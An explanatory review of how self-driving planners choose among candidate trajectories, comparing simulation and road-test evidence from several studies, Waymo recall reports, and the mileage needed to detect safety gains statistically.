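In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) recorded what happens when a car carries out each of a planner's candidate trajectories. They froze Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, and had it generate eight candidates at each of three moments per scene, across 525 scenes. They then simulated every candidate in AlpaSim, which gave 12,600 drives from 1,575 decisions. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, its score is the car's progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

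Wang and colleagues trained a small network on these outcomes to choose among the eight trajectories. They divided the scenes into five groups so that the network never chose a trajectory for a scene it had trained on.

| How the planner chooses | Collision or road departure | Score | Regret | Picks a best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample (Alpamayo's default) | 6.41% | 0.5635 | 0.0611 | 23.9% |
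| At random | 6.10% | 0.5660 | 0.0586 | 23.8% |
| Learned selector | 4.93% | 0.5734 | 0.0512 | 34.8% |
| Learned selector without scene information | 5.65% | 0.5710 | 0.0536 | 34.5% |

The learned selector reduced collisions and road departures by 23 per cent compared with the default, from about 101 to 78 in 1,575 decisions, and by 19 per cent compared with a random pick. The random pick is probably the better baseline, because Alpamayo's first sample should be no better or worse than its other seven, and the difference between the default and the random pick is presumably chance. The combined reduction is statistically clear against both baselines. Taken separately, the drop in collisions is not clear against the default, and the drop in road departures is not clear against a random pick.

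The selector achieved much less of the possible gain in score. The best candidates average 0.625, so its gain of 0.0099 over the default was only 16 per cent of what a perfect selector would have gained. Nearly all of that gain came from avoiding collisions and road departures. Drives without either score about 0.60 on average, so avoiding them in 1.48 per cent of decisions adds about 0.009 to the average score. The safer choices therefore didn't reduce progress on average, but they hardly increased it either.

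In AlpaSim, even perfect selection would recover less than half of the missing points and leave the score far below 1. On NAVSIM, the best of a planner's candidates usually average 98 or more out of 100, though the two scores measure different things.

### A selector without scene information

The selector is a network with 1.7 million parameters. Its inputs are a candidate's 64 positions and a list of 4,096 numbers that Alpamayo has already computed from the camera images and driving instructions. For each candidate, it outputs a relative score, a collision risk and a road-departure risk.

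Wang and colleagues also trained a version that received zeros in place of the 4,096 numbers, leaving only the shape and speed of each candidate as input. This version still achieved about half of the full version's reduction in collisions and road departures relative to the default, and almost 40 per cent of its reduction relative to a random pick. Some trajectories, such as those with sharp swerves, are probably riskier in almost any scene. The generator also used the camera images to produce the candidates, so their shapes carry some information about the scene.

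Scene information mainly reduced collisions, which occurred in 1.57 per cent of decisions with it and 2.23 per cent without it. Road departures stayed at about 3.4 per cent, so the selector apparently gets little information about where the road ends from the list of 4,096 numbers. A third version received all 3,086 such lists that Alpamayo computes, instead of only the last one. Its average score was slightly higher, at 0.5752, but its collision rate rose by 0.57 percentage points. More information should not make a selector worse, so differences of half a percentage point in this experiment call for caution.

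Before comparing scores, the selector removes every candidate that is riskier than another. Suppose candidate A has a predicted collision risk of 2 per cent and a road-departure risk of 3 per cent, while B has 4 and 5 per cent. The selector removes B because A is safer on both counts. On average, 2.2 of the eight candidates remain, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

This rule needs no threshold and always leaves at least one candidate, but it can keep a dangerous one. If C has a collision risk of 1 per cent and a road-departure risk of 30 per cent, the rule keeps C because no other candidate has a lower collision risk, and the car follows C if C scores higher than A. When all eight candidates are dangerous, the rule still picks one, so a real car would need a separate emergency stop.

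Selecting a trajectory takes 0.75 milliseconds on a graphics processor, not counting the time Alpamayo takes to generate the candidates. Simulating a single candidate took about 111 seconds.

Wang and colleagues adopted the filter rule after analysing outcomes on the same 525 scenes, so part of the benefit may come from fitting the rule to them. They call the comparison exploratory and have kept 35 other scenes unused. The experiment also tests one choice at a time, so the selector never chooses again in a situation that its earlier choice created. The results therefore can't show whether it would correct its mistakes or keep switching between plans.

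### Adding a selector that chooses repeatedly

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated trajectory choices. Its simulator takes the bird's-eye-view features that the planner computed from recorded images, and shifts and rotates them to match the car's new position. The simulation is fast because it doesn't render new camera images, but other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

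One study added a learned selector to a diffusion generator and trained it by reinforcement learning. The selector's reward after each simulated drive depended on the lowest time to collision during the drive and on whether the car had made slightly more progress than the human driver. The selector therefore learned from the consequences of its own choices, whereas NAVSIM scorers learn from an evaluator's scores for single plans.

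Gao and colleagues measured collisions in 512 risky clips and progress in 512 others:

| Version | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Covers the full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 53.3% | 26.4% | 51.6% |
| Selector added, generator unchanged | 33.7% | 16.6% | 72.8% |
| Generator retrained, no selector | 28.7% | 10.4% | 39.1% |
| Same, then trained again on human driving | 40.3% | 19.7% | 52.7% |
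| Generator and selector trained together | 23.4% | 9.2% | 73.6% |

Adding the selector prevented collisions in about 100 of the 512 risky clips, and the car made more progress. This is the best evidence so far that selection with a fixed generator can help over a whole drive. Retraining the generator reduced collisions further, but the car covered the full distance less often. Further training on human driving restored the progress but undid almost half the safety gain. Training the selector and generator together gave the fewest collisions and the most progress.

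The improvement was measured on risky clips, so its size is weak evidence of the benefit in ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues found these clips by letting the original generator drive with randomly picked candidates and keeping the clips where this led to a high collision risk. A selector has the most room to reduce collisions in such clips. Even with the selector, a third of the clips ended in a collision.

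The benefit also depended on how the selector was trained. With the same generator, the collision rate was 42.6 per cent when the selector's network started from random weights, only about half the improvement achieved when it started from the planner's existing weights.

Gao and colleagues then varied the number of candidates for the jointly trained planner, which had trained with 32:

| Candidates | Collisions | Covers the full distance |
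|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 26.6% | 71.1% |
| 32 | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 25.2% | 81.6% |
| 128 | 23.4% | 81.4% |

Collisions stop falling at 32 candidates, while progress improves up to 64. The rise to 25.2 per cent is a difference of nine clips and is probably noise. As on NAVSIM, adding ordinary samples from the same generator seems to do little harm, even when there are more of them than the selector trained with.

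### Switching off a collision filter

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to test a method called CLRE on a frozen planner, VAD, which outputs a single trajectory.

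CLRE creates the missing alternatives by starting from eight different behaviors, such as braking, following VAD's plan or moving sideways, and optimizing each to reduce a hand-written penalty score. It then removes any candidate that would bring the car's outline within 5 centimetres of the outline VAD predicts for another road user in the next three seconds, and drives the remaining candidate with the lowest score. If none remain, the car follows the centre of its route, while a radar limits its speed and can trigger full braking.

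On all 220 routes, the complete method raised the driving score from 42.3 to 55.9 and reduced collisions from 117 to 97. That comparison mixes new trajectories, selection and radar braking. Hu and colleagues isolated the filter on the first 36 routes by switching it off and leaving everything else in place:

| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Routes completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
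| Full method | 10 | 3.18 | 22 | 63.6 |
| Without the collision filter | 17 | 5.40 | 20 | 58.3 |
| Without radar limits and smoother braking | 16 | 4.98 | 22 | 61.6 |
| Without the reward for progress | 2 | 0.79 | 15 | 53.1 |

The car drove almost exactly the same distance with and without the filter, so slower driving can't explain the difference. The cost function already penalizes closeness to other road users, but progress can outweigh that penalty, and progress was the largest term in 94 per cent of the optimizations while the car was moving. A filter rejects a candidate that comes too close, however much progress it makes. In one scene, the lowest-cost candidate overlapped a pedestrian's predicted position by 30 centimetres. The filter rejected it, and the car followed a candidate that passed with 96 centimetres of clearance.

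The evidence is weak, though, because if the filter had no effect and collisions were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 17 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The last row shows why collisions alone are a poor measure of a selector. Without a reward for progress, the car had only two collisions, but it often stalled before it reached the dangerous part of the route.

A stricter filter would not necessarily be safer, because the car would rely on its backup plan more often. Hu and colleagues check candidates against only the most probable movement of each road user. When they required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share of situations in which no candidate passed rose from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent.

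VAD needs 132 milliseconds per step, and CLRE adds another 100. CARLA pauses while the planner computes, so this delay doesn't affect the simulated results, but it would affect driving on a real road.

### Searching for trajectories in HUGSIM

HUGSIM is a closed-loop test with rendered camera images. Xu and colleagues ran DrivoR on it with and without TOAD, their search method, which is guided by DrivoR's own scorer. They tuned neither DrivoR nor TOAD for HUGSIM. The generator and scorer were the same in both cases, but TOAD could find trajectories outside the original set.

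| Source of the scenes | No-collision score | Route completion | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360 | 44.0 → 49.5 | 28.8 → 26.9 | 17.7 → 18.4 |
| nuScenes | 57.0 → 69.1 | 54.2 → 60.9 | 39.7 → 49.9 |
| PandaSet | 50.8 → 57.3 | 58.3 → 54.5 | 35.1 → 38.0 |
| Waymo | 64.0 → 70.3 | 56.5 → 51.1 | 44.2 → 42.8 |

The no-collision score rose on all four datasets. On three of them the car completed less of its route, and on Waymo this lowered the overall score despite the safety gain. More cautious driving probably explains part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because on nuScenes the no-collision score rose even though the car completed more of its route.

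Rao and colleagues tested DriveTTO on the same 345 scenarios. DriveTTO adds a second planner's candidates and scorer, so the comparison doesn't isolate selection. It also ran with settings specific to HUGSIM, whereas TOAD kept its NAVSIM settings. Their runs also differ in the navigation commands. In one pair, both DrivoR and DriveTTO always received the command "straight", while a further DriveTTO run used the commands that the simulator supplied. The table weights every scenario equally:

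| Planner | No-collision score | Route completion | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, published result | 55.7 | 49.8 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 63.3 | 48.5 | 38.3 |
| DrivoR, always "straight" | 55.5 | 48.2 | 34.0 |
| DriveTTO, always "straight" | 57.9 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
| DriveTTO, supplied commands | 58.2 | 54.5 | 40.1 |

With the same commands, DriveTTO improved the HD-Score by 4.1 points. The often-quoted score of 40.1 includes another two points from better commands. Those commands helped only in scenarios with turns, and Rao and colleagues didn't run DrivoR with them. TOAD did more to prevent collisions, while DriveTTO got the car further along its route. With the supplied commands, DriveTTO's no-collision score was slightly lower than DrivoR's published one on nuScenes (55.5) and PandaSet (50.0), and higher on the other two datasets.

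An engineer who cares most about collisions would therefore prefer TOAD, despite its lower HD-Score. But Rao and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their 345 scenarios come from just 49 locations, so small differences between the rows mean little.

HUGSIM also pauses until the planner has finished, then moves the car and traffic forward by a quarter of a second. This favours slow methods. Full DriveTTO takes 1.31 seconds per plan on NAVSIM, which would span more than five of HUGSIM's steps. Rao and colleagues didn't measure the delay of the HUGSIM version, so it is unknown how well it would drive in real time.

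### How well NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving

Most of the evidence on selection comes from NAVSIM, so the value of that evidence depends on whether planners with better NAVSIM scores drive better. *NAVSIM* compared PDMS with the closed-loop scores of five types of planner in nuPlan's reactive simulator. PDMS followed those scores more closely than did nuPlan's older open-loop score, which mainly measures distance from the human trajectory. Navhard's two-stage test follows closed-loop results even more closely.

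Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the planners in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
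| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

PDMS ranks whole planners well, but the collision score does not. With only eight planners, the collision score's correlation of 0.45 is indistinguishable from zero. All eight score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the score barely separates them, and repeated Bench2Drive runs of one planner differ by about five points. The planners also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data.

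SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It has the best scores of the eight on collisions, road departures and time to collision, and ranks third on PDMS, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but the Bench2Drive scoring rules they used report slow driving separately and leave it out of the driving score. Caution could still have lowered SafeDrive's score in other ways, for example by leaving it stuck in traffic.

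Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, show more directly why a good NAVSIM collision score can mislead. They removed DrivoR's camera images of the current scene and replaced them with stored features from up to ten earlier drives past the same place. The planner then had information about the road, but none about the traffic around it except what its own speed and acceleration implied. After some retraining, it still scored as follows:

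| Input | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Neither | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |

A planner with no view of other road users lost only 0.7 points more to collisions than one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues found that the planner without this view drove more slowly, especially where traffic is usually dense. If the car was already braking for a red light or the vehicle ahead, it could keep braking for the remaining four seconds. Replacing the camera-based planner with the one that couldn't see other road users caused much larger losses on Bench2Drive, where the car has to keep reacting over a whole route.

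A planner with a better collision score than another in NAVSIM can have a worse one in HUGSIM. In NAVSIM, DrivoR scores 99.1 for avoiding collisions, and UniAD, an older planner that outputs one trajectory, scores 97.8. In Xu and colleagues' HUGSIM results, averaged over all scenarios, DrivoR's no-collision score is 55.7 and UniAD's is 67.7. UniAD completes slightly less of its routes, which may account for some of the difference.

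The two benchmarks can also give opposite results for the same change to a planner. TOAD lowered DrivoR's collision score on navtest from 99.1 to 99.0 but raised its no-collision score in HUGSIM by more than seven points. Navhard, which uses synthetic views, also showed an improvement. Navhard therefore seems more informative than navtest for judging whether a new selector prevents collisions, because nearly every planner already scores close to 99 on navtest.

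## Evidence from public roads

On a road, the car follows only one of the candidate trajectories, so researchers can't measure the best available score or the selection regret as they can in a simulator, where they can drive every candidate. A safety driver also takes over before most crashes would happen, so road tests usually count takeovers. These depend on the driver's judgement, but they happen often enough to compare planners over a few hundred miles.

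### Early tests in Las Vegas and San Francisco

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of DriveIRL, a planner, on the Las Vegas Strip for the self-driving company Motional. DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories by combining a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking to moderate speeding up, with curves that bring the car back to its route. A safety filter then removes dangerous candidates. It checks whether the car could follow each one for one second and then brake firmly while staying at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes hard.

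A small network ranks the remaining candidates by how closely they resemble human driving. It learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that human drivers maximise some unknown reward and tries to infer that reward from recordings. If r(τ) is the network's score for a candidate, the model assumes that a human would choose it with probability

P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τᵢ).

Training raises this probability for the candidate closest to the human driver's trajectory. Unlike the scorers trained on NAVSIM's checks, which learn to predict collisions, DriveIRL's scorer learns to predict human choices, so DriveIRL relies on its filter to rule out collisions.

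In 3,000 simulated scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent, or from about nine scenarios to three. The road test was too short to confirm the benefit. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behavior. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. Even at the rate without the filter, one intervention per 4.4 miles, the car would have about a one-in-five chance of driving 6.9 miles without an intervention.

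Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, kept a learned planner that outputs a single trajectory and created alternatives only when needed. Their fallback layer checks the trajectory for collisions, traffic violations and physically impossible movements. If it fails, the layer generates lane-following and emergency-stop trajectories, and the car follows the acceptable one closest to the original plan. The simulated results per 1,000 miles were:

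| Event | Learned planner only | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback prevented 95 per cent of the learned planner's collisions, but the planner still collided once every 217 miles, compared with once every 11 miles without the fallback.

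Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco, with the fallback in control 7.9 per cent of the time. They conclude that the system also improved safety on the road, but they didn't test the learned planner there without the fallback. The 7.9 per cent measures how often the rules rejected the network's plan, and we can't tell from it how many of those plans would have ended in a crash.

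### How TreeIRL generates and picks candidates

Motional's later planner, TreeIRL, generates better candidates. According to Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), most of DriveIRL's candidates brake or accelerate too much for the scene, and sometimes the filter rejects all of them. TreeIRL instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo, to find candidates that suit the scene.

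The search plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step, it can choose one of five values of jerk. This gives about 150 billion possible sequences, far too many to try, so the planner runs 400 rounds of the following procedure:

1. Start from the car's current state and follow the most promising actions through the tree.
2. On reaching an action that no earlier round has tried, add it to the tree.
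3. Estimate how the rest of the eight seconds would go if the car then followed IDM, the car-following rule that PDM-Closed also uses.
4. Update the average reward of every action along the way.

The reward is a sum of hand-weighted terms for collisions, clearance, speed and comfort. In step 1, the planner picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + 0.2 × √((N + 1) / (n(a) + 1)),

where Q(a) is the action's average reward so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all five actions. After 100 tries, an action that the search has tried four times gets a bonus of 0.90, while one that it has tried 50 times gets only 0.28. The search therefore spends most of its time on good actions but still returns to neglected ones.

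TreeIRL takes 100 trajectories from the most visited branches, and a learned scorer picks the most human-like one. The scorer works like DriveIRL's and was trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving. Generating the candidates takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

The planner controls only the car's speed, while the car follows the centre of its lane. The results below therefore cover when and how hard to brake or accelerate, but not whether selection helps a car swerve or change lanes safely.

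### TreeIRL and six other planners

Tomov and colleagues first compared seven planners on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios from Las Vegas, with replayed traffic:

| Planner | How it plans | Scenarios with an at-fault collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Car-following rule | 2% | 90% | 92% |
| PBP | Network that imitates human drivers | 5% | 92% | 97% |
| Gigaflow | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 89% | 38% |
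| MCTS | Same tree search as TreeIRL, no learned scorer | 1% | 96% | 98% |
| DriveIRL | Fixed range of accelerations, learned scorer | 1% | 90% | 99% |
| DriveIRL-Safe | DriveIRL with a safety filter | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| TreeIRL | Tree search, learned scorer | 1% | 92% | 98% |

Gigaflow's poor comfort score comes from Motional's own reimplementation, because the original code was not available. Five planners tie at 1 per cent for collisions, but after rounding this could mean anything from about 35 to 105 scenarios. Tomov and colleagues therefore also compared the four most promising planners on 134 scenarios in which another vehicle cuts in at close range, in 717 more detailed simulations of difficult situations, and on public roads in Las Vegas. The takeover and slow-driving counts below follow from the miles per event in the paper:

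| Measure | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | MCTS | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in hard cut-ins | 34% | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Front collisions in detailed simulations | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Autonomous miles on the road | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| – to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| – at traffic lights | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
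| – when another vehicle cut in | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Reports of slow driving | 11 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as almost 100 times safer than DriveIRL on the road. That figure matches only the takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, which fell from one every 2.6 miles to none in 268 miles. The true rate could still be as high as one every 90 miles, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. The rate of all safety takeovers fell about 12-fold.

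They also write that the road results favor TreeIRL on every measure, but their table has exceptions. MCTS had no reports of slow driving, and automatic measurements found mild uncomfortable braking once in DriveIRL's 64 miles, compared with once every 16 miles for TreeIRL.

### Road tests that changed only the selection step

Much of TreeIRL's advantage over DriveIRL could come from better candidate trajectories. The two planners also used different software to smooth their trajectories before the car followed them. Two other comparisons in the same table are more useful for judging selection because they keep the generator and smoothing software the same.

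DriveIRL-Safe adds a filter before DriveIRL's scorer. The filter reduced safety takeovers per mile by a factor of 4.7 (95 per cent confidence interval about 2.6 to 8.8). Takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead fell from 25 to one, even though the car drove farther with the filter. Takeovers at traffic lights fell much less, from one every 8 miles to one every 13, as expected, because the filter checks only the distance to other vehicles. This comparison is the strongest road evidence that selection can improve safety without changing the generator.

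With the filter, however, DriveIRL-Safe drew reports of slow driving twice as often, and reports of discomfort rose by about two thirds. Tomov and colleagues explain that the filter can leave too few candidates for a smooth ride at a reasonable speed. TreeIRL, whose generator offers many variations on a suitable maneuver, had only two reports of slow driving in 268 miles.

MCTS and TreeIRL run the same tree search, but MCTS follows the search's top choice, while TreeIRL uses the learned scorer to choose among 100 candidates. The scorer reduced takeovers per mile by a factor of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.7. If the scorer made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3 per cent of the time. In the simulated cut-ins, collisions also fell, from about 42 scenarios to 25.

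There are two possible reasons why a scorer trained to recognise human-like driving would prevent collisions. Its network processes the whole scene, while the tree search covers only the car and whichever vehicle is predicted to be ahead. People also tend to brake early when another car begins to drift towards their lane, so a human-like trajectory may often be safer.

Both confidence intervals assume that takeovers are independent and that the planners faced equally difficult traffic. Errors in the safety drivers' judgement also affect the results. Tomov and colleagues re-simulated the takeovers and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. Drivers may also wait longer before interrupting a planner that brakes smoothly, so part of the apparent safety gain may only reflect a more comfortable ride.

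### Training a scorer on takeovers

Takeovers can also provide training data. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that already drives production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai under human supervision. Ten times a second, the planner generates 32 six-second trajectories and follows the one its selection network rates highest. When a driver takes over, the car saves a recording of the 30 seconds before and after. The study used 11,162 of these recordings.

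Drivers sometimes react too late, and sometimes they take over when the car's plan was fine, so the researchers couldn't simply treat the driver's response as the right answer. Instead, they created versions of each human correction that began between half a second and two and a half seconds earlier, and added them to the planner's own trajectories and random variations on those trajectories. They then trained a scorer to prefer candidates close to what the driver did and to give lower ratings to trajectories that led to a takeover within six seconds.

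To test the scorer, they used 15,202 moments of ordinary human driving with 133 candidates each. Of these, 128 came from the planner and five were variations on the human driver's actual path. The table gives the average distance between the chosen trajectory and that path over six seconds:

| Who chooses | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 5.00 m |
| Hand-written rules | 3.76 m |
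| Scorer trained only to match human drivers | 1.75 m |
| Scorer also trained on takeovers | 1.56 m |
| Best available candidate | 0.33 m |

The final scorer achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over a random pick, but it chose the closest candidate only 12 per cent of the time. The remaining gap of 1.2 metres doesn't measure danger, because a car 1.5 metres behind the human driver's position may be perfectly safe, while one 1.5 metres to the side may be in another lane. The best available distance is also smaller than it would be on the road, because the candidates included variations on the human's future path, which a planner would not have.

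Ren and colleagues use this scorer to choose better training targets for the seconds before each takeover, then retrain the planner on those targets. The scorer does not run while the car is driving. In 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from recordings, the retrained planner succeeded in 81.6 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for the original and 75.3 per cent for a planner retrained on the recorded human driving. Using five random variations of each planned trajectory instead of three lowered the success rate by about three points, so more candidates did not help here either.

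The paper has no road results for the retrained planner. Retraining changed both the trajectories the planner generates and how it ranks them, so the gain in simulation can't be attributed to selection alone.

### Recalls after wrong priorities

A company that discovers a safety defect in its cars must report it to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has filed reports that partly explain why its cars made dangerous choices.

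Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a car that hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo, such a collision can occur only if the pole stands within the boundaries of the road with no hard edge around it on the map, the perception system has given it a low "damage score", it is in the car's intended path, and there is nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

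A low damage score was therefore only part of the problem. Waymo doesn't define the score, doesn't mention it in its account of the Phoenix crash, and left the form's field for the cause blank. If the score estimates how much harm a collision would do, as the name suggests, the car may have treated the pole as something harmless, such as a plastic bag. The error would then be in the information used to choose the trajectory, not in the weights. Waymo changed the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles.

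Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a clearer case of wrong priorities. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and this caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car was in the bus's way and moved it to clear the path. A safe option was available throughout, because a stopped car only had to stay where it was. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

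This failure shows that a change in one part of the software can disrupt a ranking that worked before. With Waymo's fix, the cars no longer ranked clearing the way above waiting for the bus, but the fix may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record, an online case registry, most of the incidents reported to the agency came after Waymo had finished updating its cars.

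Another recall concerned freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The fix improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the cars down when they detected they might be in one.

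*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 later incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes: eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. Waymo has stopped all freeway trips until it finds a lasting solution.

None of these three filings mentions candidate trajectories or a cost function, so the wrong priorities may have come from a different kind of planning software. The filings also leave out cases where the same priorities led to a good choice. They are useful examples of what a scorer can get wrong, but they can't show whether selection makes a car safer overall.

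### How many miles a fair test would take

Driving 500 miles without a crash is weak evidence of safety. If a car crashes at an average rate of r per mile, independently of earlier crashes, its chance of completing 500 miles without a crash is e^(−500r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is 0.006. At 95 per cent confidence, a crash-free test of 500 miles therefore rules out only rates above 6 crashes per 1,000 miles. It can't rule out SafetyNet's simulated rate with the fallback, which was 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Motional's tests also had safety drivers to prevent crashes, so an absence of crashes would show even less about the planner.

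Comparing two selectors takes many more miles. Suppose both drive the same distance, and a new selector reduces crashes by a share d. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test must last until the old selector has had about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/(1 − d)) / [ln(1 − d)]²

crashes. For a reduction of 20 per cent, this gives 355 crashes with the old selector and 284 with the new one. For a reduction of 23 per cent, which is what AlpaSafe's selector achieved for collisions and road departures in simulation, the old selector would still need about 260. Halving the crash rate would be much easier to detect, at around 50.

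The distance for each selector is the number of crashes divided by the old selector's crash rate. The first two rates in this table come from the tests above, and the others are round numbers for illustration:

| Event and rate with the old selector | Miles per selector to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|
| One safety takeover per 17.9 miles (TreeIRL) | 6,400 |
| 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles (SafetyNet in simulation) | 77,000 |
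| One crash per 100,000 miles | 35.5 million |
| One crash per million miles | 355 million |
| One crash per 10 million miles | 3.55 billion |

A company could detect a reduction in takeovers within months using a few cars, but it would need a large fleet to detect a reduction in serious crashes. Rivers puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles. If each drove 50,000 miles a year and half of them used each selector, the comparison would take just over three years at a rate of one crash per million miles. Apart from the selector, the software would have to stay unchanged for that long, but Waymo had to replace the release behind the school-bus failures within three months.

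Published comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers don't isolate the selector's effect on safety. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of roads.

A developer can learn more from each mile by running a second selector in the background and recording when it would have chosen a different trajectory. Two good selectors probably agree most of the time, and only their disagreements can show which is safer. The developer could simulate both choices at those moments, much as Tomov and colleagues re-simulated their takeovers. This would need far less driving than waiting for crashes, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulator predicts what other road users would have done.
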